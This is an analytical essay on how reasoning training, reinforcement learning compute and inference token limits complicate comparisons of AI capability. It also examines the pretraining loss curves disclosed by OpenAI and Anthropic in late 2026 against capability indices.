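For years this omission mattered little. Epoch AI estimates that pretraining made up 90% to 99% of a language model's training compute when the EU drafted its AI Act, so more training compute nearly always meant more pretraining. Models also usually answered with little written reasoning, so the compute used for each answer depended mostly on the model's size. Neither condition holds for reasoning models.

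### Compute outside pretraining

Epoch AI's best guess is that OpenAI built o1, the first well-known reasoning model, by training GPT-4o further with reinforcement learning that took less than 10% of GPT-4o's pretraining compute. At its high reasoning setting, o1 scored 77% on GPQA Diamond and 95% on MATH Level 5, compared with 48% and 50% for GPT-4o. Using the same compute for extra pretraining would have added at most half a point on GPQA Diamond, at the rate of 12 points per tenfold increase in compute that Epoch AI measured on that benchmark.

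The estimated amount of compute used for reinforcement learning varies widely between models. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale?* (2025) puts it at about 6 × 10²³ operations for DeepSeek-R1, or 20% of the pretraining compute of its base model, DeepSeek-V3. Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra used about 10²³ operations, less than 1% of its base model's pretraining compute, and Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning used less than 0.01%.

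The figure for DeepSeek-R1 is probably too high. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* reports that DeepSeek used 100,000 H800 GPU-hours for the reinforcement learning of R1-Zero, a sister model to which Epoch AI has applied the same 20% figure. Even at their top speed for 16-bit arithmetic, the chips could have performed only about 3.6 × 10²³ operations. They probably ran much more slowly, because reinforcement learning spends much of its time generating text. When Epoch AI estimates training costs, it assumes 15% to 35% of top speed for pretraining and 5% to 20% for reinforcement learning. At 5% to 20% of top speed, DeepSeek's 100,000 GPU-hours would amount to between 2 × 10²² and 7 × 10²² operations, or roughly 0.5% to 2% of the pretraining compute. Using 8-bit arithmetic could double these figures.

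The share has grown quickly from this low base. OpenAI said it trained o3 with ten times as much compute as o1, almost certainly meaning reinforcement learning compute, and released o3 four months after o1. Epoch AI estimated that reinforcement learning compute in general was growing about tenfold every three to five months, while pretraining compute grew four- to fivefold a year. Growth has to slow once reinforcement learning takes up most of the compute budget, and at least one developer has reached that point. Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026) reports that Cursor, which makes a coding assistant, disclosed that it used more compute on reinforcement learning for its Composer 1.5 model than on pretraining the base model.

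Some models need little reinforcement learning because they learn from others that have already had a lot. Before any reinforcement learning, Nvidia trained Llama-Nemotron on worked solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, and Microsoft trained Phi-4-reasoning on solutions from OpenAI's o3-mini. Neither model's training compute total includes the compute that DeepSeek and OpenAI used to train theirs. Developers also train reward models, which grade a model's answers during reinforcement learning, and may use other models to write the practice tasks. Epoch AI's compute figures add up pretraining and post-training but exclude such auxiliary uses.

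The same trained model can also get different scores depending on how many tokens it generates. Claude 3.7 Sonnet generates two to three times as many tokens as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and turning on its "extended thinking" mode multiplies this by another 10 to 20. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's training compute is the same in every setting, so its scores fall on a vertical line when plotted against training compute.

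### Compute-equivalent gain

One way to keep training compute as the common unit is to ask how much more of it would have produced the same improvement. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, called this the compute-equivalent gain. The calculation has four steps:

1. Measure the score of a model trained with compute C, without the improvement.
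2. Measure the score with the improvement, at the same C.
3. Estimate the compute C′ that a model without the improvement would need to reach the higher score.
4. Divide C′ by C.

Davidson and colleagues estimated a compute multiplier for changes made after pretraining. They ran no experiments and relied on published results, which often gave only a lower bound. In one case, OpenAI had a 6-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 write 100 solutions to each school mathematics problem and used a fine-tuned copy, the verifier, to choose among them. This system beat the 175-billion-parameter version, which had no verifier and had taken about 26 times as much compute to train. The multiplier was therefore more than 26.

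| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | Extra training compute | Inference compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning to use a calculator, search engine and other tools (Toolformer) | Over 20 on factual, mathematical and date questions | 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Prompting the model to reason step by step | Over 9 on many benchmarks | None | 10 times |
| Verifier choosing among 100 solutions | Over 26 on a mathematics benchmark | 0.05% | 200 times |
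| Agent that searches over possible actions (LATS) | Over 10 on a coding benchmark | None | 80 times |
| Fine-tuning on carefully cleaned scientific text | About 5 on science and technical benchmarks, over 67 on mathematics | 10% | Unchanged |
| Training to follow instructions (InstructGPT) | Over 3,900 at following instructions, over 130 on some language benchmarks, none on many others | 0.3% | Unchanged |

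Most of the techniques had gains above 5 with very little extra training. Several relied on much more inference compute, which the gain does not include, so a method that uses 200 times as much compute for every answer can look like a training improvement that took almost no compute.

The highest figures are the least meaningful. InstructGPT's 3,900 is based on human raters' preferences, which OpenAI had trained it to satisfy. If additional pretraining hardly raises a score, C′ can also be enormous for an enhancement that improves the score only slightly. For tasks that a plain language model cannot do at all, such as operating laboratory equipment, C′ does not exist. Davidson and colleagues also suspect that, as with changes to pretraining, the separate gains cannot simply be multiplied. *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements* tried to project such gains but concluded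 that the data were insufficient and that its own analysis relied on an ill-defined "average task".

In Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025), Anson Ho and Arden Berg estimated the increase in pretraining compute that would match the gain from reasoning training. They fitted a sigmoid to the scores of OpenAI's GPT models against pretraining compute, found the compute at which the curve reached the reasoning model's score, and divided it by the compute of the presumed base model. The gain was about 9-fold for o1 at its high setting, compared with GPT-4o on GPQA Diamond. Their central estimate across several model pairs and three benchmarks is about 10-fold, within a range of 1 to 100.

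The ECI gives a similar estimate. In a late-2025 version of the index, Epoch AI gave o1 a score of 142.3 and the November 2024 version of GPT-4o a score of 129.8. At 9 to 11 points per tenfold increase in compute, that 12.5-point gap is equivalent to 14 to 24 times as much compute. The sigmoid method may give a lower figure because the GPT models differ in methods as well as compute, which makes their fitted curve too steep and understates the extra pretraining needed to match o1.

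Some of the gain comes from longer answers. To separate this from the effect of training, Ho and Berg compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, assuming that the newer model is the older one with added reasoning training. Without extended thinking, Claude 3.7 had about half of the total gain on a logarithmic scale, so a tenfold gain would be a factor of about 3.2 from training multiplied by a factor of about 3.2 from extended thinking. This somewhat overstates the effect of training, because Claude 3.7 writes longer answers even with extended thinking turned off.

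The gain from reasoning varies widely between tasks. With up to 64,000 tokens of thinking, Claude 3.7's gain was four times as large on Mock AIME, a practice mathematics competition, as on GPQA Diamond. Reasoning models scored more than five points higher on most of the benchmarks that Ho and Berg checked, but about 10% showed essentially no improvement. Reasoning also brought little benefit on GeoBench and a creative writing test. A likely reason is that a computer can check a mathematical answer, which gives reinforcement learning a clear signal, whereas a story is harder to judge. This does not explain every case, since o1 beat GPT-4.5 on a test of open-ended, creative answers.

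A single tenfold gain would raise scores once and leave the later rate of progress unchanged. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found both a jump and a faster rate on the ECI, METR's time horizon and a mathematics index. Separate lines for reasoning models and other models fit these measures best, with reasoning models improving about two to three times as fast. WeirdML, which gives models five attempts and no external tools, showed no acceleration, though it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models. Reinforcement learning, reasoning length and inference compute all increased within a few months of each other, so the trends cannot show how much each contributed.

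### Scaling curves for reinforcement learning

A developer can study one of these causes directly by measuring performance during a reinforcement learning run. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* fits the results with

pass rate = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

This is the logistic curve used for benchmark scores, with reinforcement learning compute, C, on a logarithmic horizontal axis. The floor, R₀, is the pass rate before this training begins, and the ceiling, A, is the asymptote that the pass rate approaches as compute grows. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its eventual gain, and B sets the steepness of the curve.

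Suppose a run starts at a pass rate of 0.20 and has an asymptote of 0.60, a midpoint of 5,000 GPU-hours and a B of 2. The pass rate is 0.40 at the midpoint and 0.56 at 15,000 GPU-hours. Further training can add at most 0.04.

The study used more than 400,000 GPU-hours, mostly to train an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems. Every 100 training steps, the researchers measured its pass rate on 1,000 problems held out from training, with 16 attempts at each. The longest run lasted 100,000 GPU-hours, and a curve fitted to the first 50,000 closely predicted the rest. For Llama 4 Scout, a larger mixture-of-experts model, a curve fitted to the first 16,000 GPU-hours remained accurate up to 45,000. Three repeats of the same recipe gave an error margin of about 0.02 for the fitted curve's asymptote.

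These are good forecasts, but they cover less than half an order of magnitude of additional compute. They also predict performance on held-out problems from the same source as the training data, which can differ from benchmark performance. For example, runs with small batches stopped improving on benchmarks while their pass rate on the held-out problems was still rising.

Different recipes can have different asymptotes, which makes them hard to compare using compute multipliers. In an early version of the recipe, using more precise arithmetic in the model's final layer raised the asymptote from 0.52 to 0.61. The less precise version would never reach a pass rate of 0.55, whatever the compute, so the multiplier at that pass rate is infinite. The same change made little difference in the final recipe for the 8-billion-parameter model, so its effect on the asymptote depended on the rest of the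 recipe.

The curve also depends on the base model and the limit on output length. Scout outperformed the smaller model using a sixth as much reinforcement learning compute. Raising the output limit during training from about 14,000 to 32,000 tokens slowed early progress but raised the asymptote.

A length limit in training can turn a measured gain into a loss when the model is tested with a higher limit. *Budget Internalization* (2026) describes a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model that received reinforcement learning with a limit of 8,000 tokens per answer. On AIME mathematics problems, it then scored 41.3 points higher than the original model when both had 8,000 tokens, but 22.3 points lower when both had 64,000. The training had taught the model to finish within 8,000 tokens, so it made little use of the additional tokens. Training on easier problems, where answers rarely reached the limit,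 better preserved the model's ability to use more tokens.

### How inference limits change scores and trends

Evaluators usually limit how many tokens a model may use on a task, partly to control costs. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, a study from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks, with limits of 5 million to 100 million tokens per attempt. The models could submit answers repeatedly and summarize their earlier work when their context window filled up. The table shows the average gain from raising the limit on the five benchmarks outside cybersecurity.

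| Benchmark | What it tests | Usual limit (tokens) | Raised limit (tokens) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert questions in many fields | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath | Very difficult mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench | Tasks on a computer's command line | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
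| HealthBench | Medical conversations | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gains on the two software benchmarks are small partly because their usual token limits are high. AISI's *More compute, more capability* (2026) reports a gain of about 25% on those benchmarks when the limit rises from 1 million to 10 million tokens. On HealthBench, models gained almost nothing even when the limit was raised more than 600-fold. More tokens seem to help most when a model can check its work, for instance by running code.

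The two large gains are imprecise and somewhat overstated. The FrontierMath sample had only 12 problems, so each problem is worth about 8 points. An attempt counted as successful if any of its submissions was correct, and in half of the attempts the evaluators told the model whether each submission was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 15.5 points with this feedback and 8.3 without it. A user who can't recognise the correct answer would benefit less.

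Success rates on cybersecurity tasks rise substantially with higher token limits. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (2026), written with the security company Irregular, raising the limit from 10 million to 50 million tokens let models solve about an additional 8% of AISI's tasks. Each doubling of the limit added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* found a similar pattern in simulated attacks on computer networks, with no plateau.

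Other studies have found that extra tokens stop helping or do harm. In *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026), two open models with 32 billion parameters did best on AIME problems with about 12,000 tokens and got worse with more. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) found that ten leading models stopped improving in long runs, and that parallel attempts were of limited use because the models often failed to pick out the correct one. That study excluded methods that compress earlier work, whereas AISI's models could use them, which may explain some of the disagreement.

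A fixed token limit can also make progress look slower than it is. AISI tracks the length of cybersecurity tasks that models complete 80% of the time, measured by how long the tasks take human experts. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) limits models to 2.5 million tokens to keep results comparable over time. In February 2026, AISI estimated that this length had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024. Longer tasks generally need more tokens, so the limit first cuts off the hardest tasks, where newer models are most likely to improve. No model completed one simulated attack, which would take an expert about 20 hours, until AISI allowed at least 30 million tokens.

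Raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the estimated task length for the best models from about 2 hours to 14. It also made the trend for models released over the previous year about 60% steeper. If the 4.7-month trend became steeper by the same proportion, the doubling time would be 2.9 months. AISI's evidence supports the direction of this effect better than its size. In May 2026 the longest task in the suite took 12 hours, so an estimate of 14 hours requires extrapolation. AISI had also said that without the 2.5-million-token limit, success rates were too high to calculate task lengths.

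The opposite mistake is to give newer models higher token limits than older ones. On a chart against training compute, an analyst would then attribute the benefit of the extra tokens to better training methods. Giving every model the same low limit avoids this but hides part of what newer models gained from training. McFadyen and colleagues recommend comparing generations over the same wide range of limits and publishing the whole curve.

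### GPT-5 and GPT-4.5

GPT-5 combines most of these difficulties. Each earlier GPT had probably used more training compute than the one before, but Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that GPT-5 used less than GPT-4.5. GPT-5 still scored 150.0 on the late-2025 ECI, compared with 137.2 for GPT-4.5. A gain of that size from pretraining alone would take roughly 15 to 27 times as much compute.

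Epoch AI attributes the drop in compute to a change in where OpenAI spent it. In its illustration, GPT-4.5 might have cost $200 million to pretrain and $2 million to post-train, a typical ratio before reasoning models. With reasoning methods, the same $2 million of post-training could achieve similar performance on a base model that cost $20 million, which would cut the total training cost about ninefold. These figures are rough, and the saving depends on the benchmark.

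OpenAI could in principle have applied the same methods to GPT-4.5. But reinforcement learning is slower and more expensive on a large model, and it needs a lot of experimentation and suitable practice data. Epoch AI thinks competition left OpenAI too little time for this, so OpenAI applied as much post-training as it could to a smaller model. Epoch AI regarded GPT-5 as an exception and expected GPT-6 to use more training compute than GPT-4.5.

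The estimate covers only the final training run. OpenAI's projected spending on research and development compute, which includes experiments, rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, so developing GPT-5 probably took more compute in total than developing GPT-4.5. GPT-5's ECI score comes from its high reasoning setting, whereas GPT-4.5 is not a reasoning model. Part of the apparent gain in training efficiency therefore comes from compute that OpenAI used for experiments or that evaluators used for longer answers.

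### Which compute to plot

Analysts can account for reinforcement learning by plotting scores against total training compute. This measure is easy to understand, and it will matter more as reinforcement learning takes a larger share of compute. It makes almost no difference for early reasoning models, because adding 2% or even 20% to DeepSeek-V3's compute does not explain R1's much higher scores. A total also treats every operation as equally useful, although an operation of reinforcement learning may improve the score far more than one of pretraining. Operations can also differ in chip time. If chips run at 10% of top speed in reinforcement learning and 30% in pretraining, each operation of reinforcement learning takes three times as long.

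Plotting each kind of compute on its own axis would avoid having to assume in advance how much of one kind is equivalent to a given amount of another. Research on how to divide a training budget suggests that this ratio is not constant. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) finds that additional pretraining is the better use of a small budget and that reinforcement learning should take a larger share as the total grows. In *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026), a simplified mathematical model, the best share for reinforcement learning first rises with the budget and then falls. Wilhelm (2026), in *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?*, proposes also dividing reinforcement learning compute into generating attempts, updating the model and grading answers.

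Plotting pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference compute on separate axes is the right choice for an experiment in which the researchers control all three, but it is much less practical for published models. Developers rarely disclose the necessary figures, and the three have often grown together, so a regression on a few dozen models could not reliably separate their effects. For published models, it is more realistic to plot total training compute, fit reasoning and non-reasoning models separately, and compare scores at matched inference limits.

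Comparing scores at a fixed cost per task doesn't require developers to disclose information about training, so it works for closed models too. It also addresses a weakness of token limits, under which an expensive model can cost far more to run than a cheap one. But the analyst still has to choose the cost. AISI's runs with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 each on average, which is trivial for a government or a large criminal group but too much for many everyday uses. Irregular suggests calculating the cost per success at several limits, by dividing the cost of all attempts by the number that succeed. The cost per success usually falls at first as the limit rises, then increases once most of the extra tokens go to attempts that will fail anyway.

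Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* argues that the cost of a given capability falls quickly, so a fixed budget also buys more each year. A rise in scores at $10 per task therefore shows what users can get for their money, but not how much more efficient training has become.

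## Pretraining loss disclosed by OpenAI and Anthropic

In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published the pretraining losses of their base models over more than three years, which developers usually keep secret. Both companies' losses fell faster in 2026 than before, though the change was much clearer for OpenAI than for Anthropic. The main capability indices did not start rising faster at the same time.

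### OpenAI's curve

Pachocki published the losses of 13 OpenAI models on November 22, 2026. OpenAI had tested every base model on the same sample of its own code, which it had kept out of the training data. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives losses of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.91 for GPT-4. 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) gives 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, and 0.732 for a model that OpenAI was still using only internally.

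A loss of 0.99 means that GPT-3.5 typically gave the correct next token a probability of about 37% (the geometric mean over all tokens). That probability was 40% for GPT-4 and 47% for GPT-6.2 Astra.

Losses fell very unevenly. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) points out that GPT-5.2 had almost the same loss as GPT-4, which was nearly three years older. Losses began to fall again with GPT-5.3. Mowshowitz concludes that, except for the larger GPT-4.5, OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning.

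Pachocki also says that a model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, and expects further transformative capabilities at losses between 0.68 and 0.70. Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, remarked that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss.

OpenAI's chart plots loss against date. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, would like to see the same chart with training compute on the horizontal axis. Without it, converting the fall in loss into effective compute requires assuming a scaling law for this particular code. If loss is proportional to compute to the power of −0.05, as in the 2020 scaling study, matching GPT-6.2 Astra's loss with GPT-4's methods would take about 36 times GPT-4's compute. A law with a floor and an exponent of 0.155 gives a factor of about 6 if the floor is 0.3, and about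 70 if it is 0.6. Both floors are guesses. The chart is therefore a much better guide to when OpenAI's pretraining improved than to how much it improved.

### The break in February 2026

Two days after OpenAI's post, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham published METR's analysis of the data. They excluded the unreleased model and fitted two straight lines that meet at a breakpoint in February 2026. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year before the breakpoint and about 0.156 a year after it, or 7.1 times as fast. The ratio ranges from about 4 to 10 depending on how the trend is fitted, according to the Swedish news site Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

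The range is wide partly because the later line covers only about nine months. The earlier line also depends heavily on GPT-3.5. Loss fell by 0.08 from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, more than three years' progress at 0.022 a year. Without GPT-3.5, the earlier line would be much flatter and the break would look sharper.

The break looks milder if the trend line follows only the lowest losses. GPT-4.5 had a loss of 0.876 in February 2025, roughly the same as the later GPT-5.5, so OpenAI already had a better base model than those it used for most of its products that year. The lowest loss fell by 0.034 in the two years from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 and by 0.115 in the 21 months from GPT-4.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra. The annual rate therefore rose roughly fourfold, from about 0.017 to 0.067. This comparison understates how sudden the change was because it spreads the recent fall over a longer period, but it doesn't treat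 OpenAI's choice of smaller models as a lack of progress.

If the faster rate lasts, OpenAI would go from the unreleased model's loss of 0.732 to 0.70 in about two and a half months. At the old rate, it would take about a year and a half.

### Delayed work arriving at once

In a forum post, *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues that public information already explains most of the break. In this account, OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problems, applied the improvements it had built up in the meantime, and used computing capacity it had been unable to use before. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model code-named Spud, which appeared around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once.

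gw estimates that five or six months passed between Spud and GPT-6.2 Astra, and by outside estimates a very large training run takes three or four months, so OpenAI could have fitted in a few successive, perhaps overlapping, increases in scale. gw does not claim to be certain that this happened, but regards it as the default explanation and faults METR for leaving it out.

If gw is right, the years when the loss barely fell and the months when it fell steeply are part of one trend, which OpenAI's releases followed unevenly. From GPT-4 to GPT-6.2 Astra, the loss fell by an average of about 0.04 a year, which is nearly twice METR's rate for the years before the break and about a quarter of its rate since then. Once OpenAI has used up the delayed improvements, the loss should fall more slowly, at roughly that average rate.

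By contrast, if research itself has become faster, the steep fall could continue. Pachocki thinks a similar burst of fundamental advances in pretraining could come as soon as 2027. The 2026 data can't show which explanation is right, because both predict a rapid fall that year. Both could also be true, since faster research could have helped OpenAI clear the backlog.

### A measurement artefact

The philosopher Toby Ord raised a different concern, that the curve's shape might be an artefact of how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz thinks this is possible but unlikely, and notes that OpenAI admits its held-out sample is small. Random noise probably didn't create the break, because every model predicted the same text, and an unusually hard or easy passage would affect them all similarly. A small sample is more of a problem if it overrepresents a kind of code that the newest models happen to predict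 well.

A change of tokeniser may also have distorted the chart. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used a tokeniser with about 100,000 entries, and OpenAI moved to one with about 200,000 for GPT-4o. Mowshowitz reports a concern that the chart may not correct for this. A larger vocabulary usually produces fewer tokens, which raises the loss per token. If the new tokeniser produced 5% fewer tokens on this code, GPT-4o's loss of 0.904 would correspond to 0.859 with the old one, a real improvement on GPT-4 that would not appear in the chart. Correcting for the change would show more improvement in the years when the chart is flat, but a tokeniser change could explain the fall in 2026 only if OpenAI had made another one.

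Ord also objected to the choice of text. Developers have put more emphasis on code in recent models, so loss on code may have fallen faster than loss in general. In Ivanov's data on open-weight models, losses on code, web text and other material correlated strongly. This weakens Ord's objection, although Ivanov did not test OpenAI's models.

Choices late in training can also change the measured loss. According to 凤凰网, Kaplan's examples include how the learning rate declines at the end of pretraining, additional training objectives, and a mismatch between the formats of the test and training data. Any of these can make a base model's loss look worse without harming the finished model. There is no public evidence that such changes caused OpenAI's break, but ruling them out would require details of each model's training.

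### Anthropic's curve

Anthropic published its own losses in Kaplan's reply of December 4. Claude 1 had a loss of 0.313 in March 2023, and Claude 3 Opus had 0.295 a year later. Three successive Sonnet models, released between June 2024 and February 2025, all had losses of about 0.279. By April 2026, Mythos Preview had a loss of 0.250. Fable 5.2, the strongest model Anthropic had released when Kaplan wrote, had 0.237, and the strongest internal model, from November, had 0.225.

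Anthropic's losses are less than a third of OpenAI's, but each company tested its models on its own code, so the difference doesn't show that Anthropic's models are better predictors. oaoage notes that only the slopes can be compared. Even that comparison requires care, because a fall of 0.02 is proportionally much larger from 0.28 than from 0.90, and the lowest achievable loss isn't known for either company.

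According to Techkoll, METR's updated analysis finds that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though the evidence is less clear than for OpenAI's. Loss fell by about 0.020 a year from Claude 1 to Mythos Preview. It then fell by 0.025 in seven months from Mythos Preview to the strongest internal model, or 0.043 a year, about twice as fast. The acceleration looks smaller if the comparison ends with Fable 5.2 instead. These averages could hide an acceleration that began with Mythos Preview itself, because they count all of its improvement in the earlier period.

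METR suggests that the contrast arises partly because OpenAI's loss was relatively flat before 2026 while Anthropic's continued to fall. This gives gw's explanation some support, because a developer with no large backlog of pretraining improvements should show a milder break, as Anthropic's curve appears to.

### Equal loss, unequal scores

Kaplan also published the models' scores on Anthropic's version of the ECI, the AECI. The table shows figures that 凤凰网 took from Kaplan's charts. The losses are comparable only between models from the same developer.

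| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
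| Anthropic internal model, August 2026 | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Anthropic internal model, September 2026 | 0.231 | 181.8 |
| Anthropic internal model, November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

The three Sonnet models predict Anthropic's code equally well, so their loss implies no difference in compute. Yet Claude 3.7 Sonnet scores 10.5 points higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The AECI scores for o1 and GPT-4.5 are nearly the same as their public index scores, so the two scales are close. At 9 to 11 points per tenfold increase in compute, the gap between the Sonnet models is equivalent to using 9 to 15 times as much compute.

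The equal losses also support Ho and Berg's assumption that Claude 3.7 Sonnet is Claude 3.5 Sonnet with added reasoning training. A substantially better base model would probably have had a lower loss, though equal losses don't prove that the two share a base model.

The gap between GPT-4o and o3 is even larger, and at the same slope is equivalent to a compute factor of 100 or more. Kaplan argues that a limit based on loss alone would stop GPT-4.5 before o3, although o3 is more capable.

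These comparisons show that loss misses much of what reinforcement learning adds, but not that loss is irrelevant to finished models. Among the seven most recent Anthropic models in the table, lower loss mostly goes with a higher score. The exception is the internal model from August, which scores 1.6 points lower than Opus 5.5 despite having a lower loss. Among Ivanov's open-weight models, loss and release date together accounted for 90% of the variation in ECI scores.

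The AECI scores in the table are not fully comparable between the two companies, because Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal configuration but could test OpenAI's only as customers use them. This difference could explain why GPT-6.2 Astra scored 3 points below Fable 5.2. It doesn't affect comparisons between the Sonnet models.

### A break in loss without a break in capability

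Neither the ECI nor METR's own index, the MCI, shows a break in trend in early 2026. If better prediction makes models more capable, the sudden fall in OpenAI's loss should have made capability scores rise faster. METR expected something of this kind because it thinks a base model's loss is probably related to at least some aspects of intelligence. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes how METR constructs the MCI.

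The AECI scores of OpenAI's models even rose more slowly in the period when the loss fell faster. In the 11 months between GPT-4o and o3, the score rose by 22 points, or 24 a year, while the loss barely changed. In the 19 months between o3 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the loss fell by 0.141, but the score rose by only about 17 points a year. The choice of models exaggerates the contrast, because the earlier period includes the one-off gain from introducing reasoning.

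The indices may be too noisy to show a small break. At 14 points a year, the frontier rises by about 10 points in nine months. If the rate had increased by half, the rise would have been about 5 points larger, which is similar to the margin of error for a single model. A sevenfold acceleration would have added more than 60 points, so the indices do rule out a proportional response.

METR researchers Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich proposed an explanation on December 5. They suggest that models also differ in how effectively they use additional output tokens. One model might reach a correct solution with 50,000 tokens of reasoning, while another with an equally good base model might repeat itself or fail to detect its mistakes. Using tokens more effectively can raise benchmark scores even when the base model's loss hardly changes. METR thinks that the balance between base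 model quality and effective token use has varied over time in OpenAI's models, and that the indices reflect both because they let models use output tokens flexibly.

Suppose an index rises by 14 points a year in 2024 and 2025, with 2 points from better base models and 12 from better use of tokens. If better base models contribute 11 points in 2026 and better use of tokens contributes 3, the index still rises by 14 points, even though the contribution of pretraining has grown more than fivefold.

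Other findings fit this account. OpenAI reports that writing out a chain of thought does not reduce a model's perplexity, so loss is a poor measure of how well a model reasons at length. Kaplan acknowledges OpenAI's finding that models can do more tasks without a chain of thought as their loss falls, so better pretraining does seem to help with the abilities that METR's account links to it. AISI's experiments also showed that the best models do much better on some tasks with higher token limits.

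The explanation's main weakness is that progress in using tokens has to slow down at about the same time as pretraining speeds up, and by a similar amount. That could happen if OpenAI moved researchers and compute from work on using tokens to pretraining, but METR's hypothesis doesn't by itself predict it. METR published the idea as a research note, which gets less review than its reports and doesn't necessarily represent the organisation's view.

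Evaluators could test this hypothesis by giving OpenAI's models from GPT-4o onwards the same problems twice, once with a very low limit on output and once with a high one. If METR is right, scores under the low limit should rise slowly until early 2026 and much faster afterwards, while scores under the high limit should show no such change. The low-limit test would have to exclude problems that no model can solve without writing out steps, since every generation would score near zero on them.

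A simpler possibility is that equal steps on the two scales don't represent equal gains. *General capability and capabilities generally*, a forum post, argues that prediction accuracy is not linear in ability. If a given reduction in loss added less capability when loss was already low, the curve could steepen without a matching rise in capability. But the effect would have to be very strong to offset a fall 4 to 10 times as fast, and Pachocki believes that recent reductions have been especially valuable.

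The post-training of the new base models may also be incomplete, as it was for GPT-4.5, which never received reasoning training on o3's scale. If OpenAI had not yet adapted its reinforcement learning to its 2026 base models, some of their potential would appear only in later releases. Capability scores would then accelerate after a delay, even if loss fell no further.

### The faster rise in Anthropic's scores

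Anthropic's index scores do show a break, but it came earlier than the one in OpenAI's loss. In its assessment of November 5, 2026, METR found that Anthropic's models had improved by 29 AECI points a year since October 2025, about twice the rate of the year and a half before. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI systems helping with Anthropic's research.

nostalgebraist, a writer on LessWrong, offers another explanation in a late-2026 comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. The frontier of the public ECI roughly doubled its speed in 2024, when reasoning models appeared. When nostalgebraist looked at each developer separately, that acceleration turned out to belong to OpenAI, which was setting the records at the time. Anthropic's models showed no acceleration in 2024, but had one of about the same size in late 2025.

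On this reading, OpenAI and Anthropic each accelerated once, rather than the frontier doubling its speed twice. Anthropic accelerated later because it began large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning later. Few people credited AI assistance for OpenAI's acceleration in 2024, when coding agents were still weak, so nostalgebraist asks why a similar change at Anthropic should need a different cause.

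The similarity in size and shape makes this a serious alternative, but the loss data suggest it is not a complete explanation. Anthropic's pretraining loss, which reinforcement learning does not affect, fell from 0.279 in February 2025 to 0.250 in April 2026 and continued to fall, so better base models probably also contributed to the rise in scores. In February 2025, eight months before METR's breakpoint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 7.6 points higher than Claude 3.6 Sonnet with no change in loss. Anthropic was therefore already getting large gains from post-training, and nostalgebraist's argument holds only if the scale of reinforcement learning increased sharply later that year.

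In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) thinks most of the acceleration probably came from AI doing more of the research, but that some came from progress becoming easier, for example through reinforcement learning. Anyone who accepts that progress is faster but doubts the contribution of AI labour has to attribute more of the acceleration to easier progress.

The size of the acceleration also depends on how an analyst draws the trend. In *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), another LessWrong user redrew METR's chart in several ways and found that a jump with the first Mythos model, followed by a rate 1.63 times the earlier one, fit the data quite well. METR had already argued against a jump alone, but this version also includes a faster trend. Unlike a faster trend without a jump, it attributes part of the gain to a single large model. The chart has so few models that the choice between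 the two versions depends heavily on which models an analyst includes.

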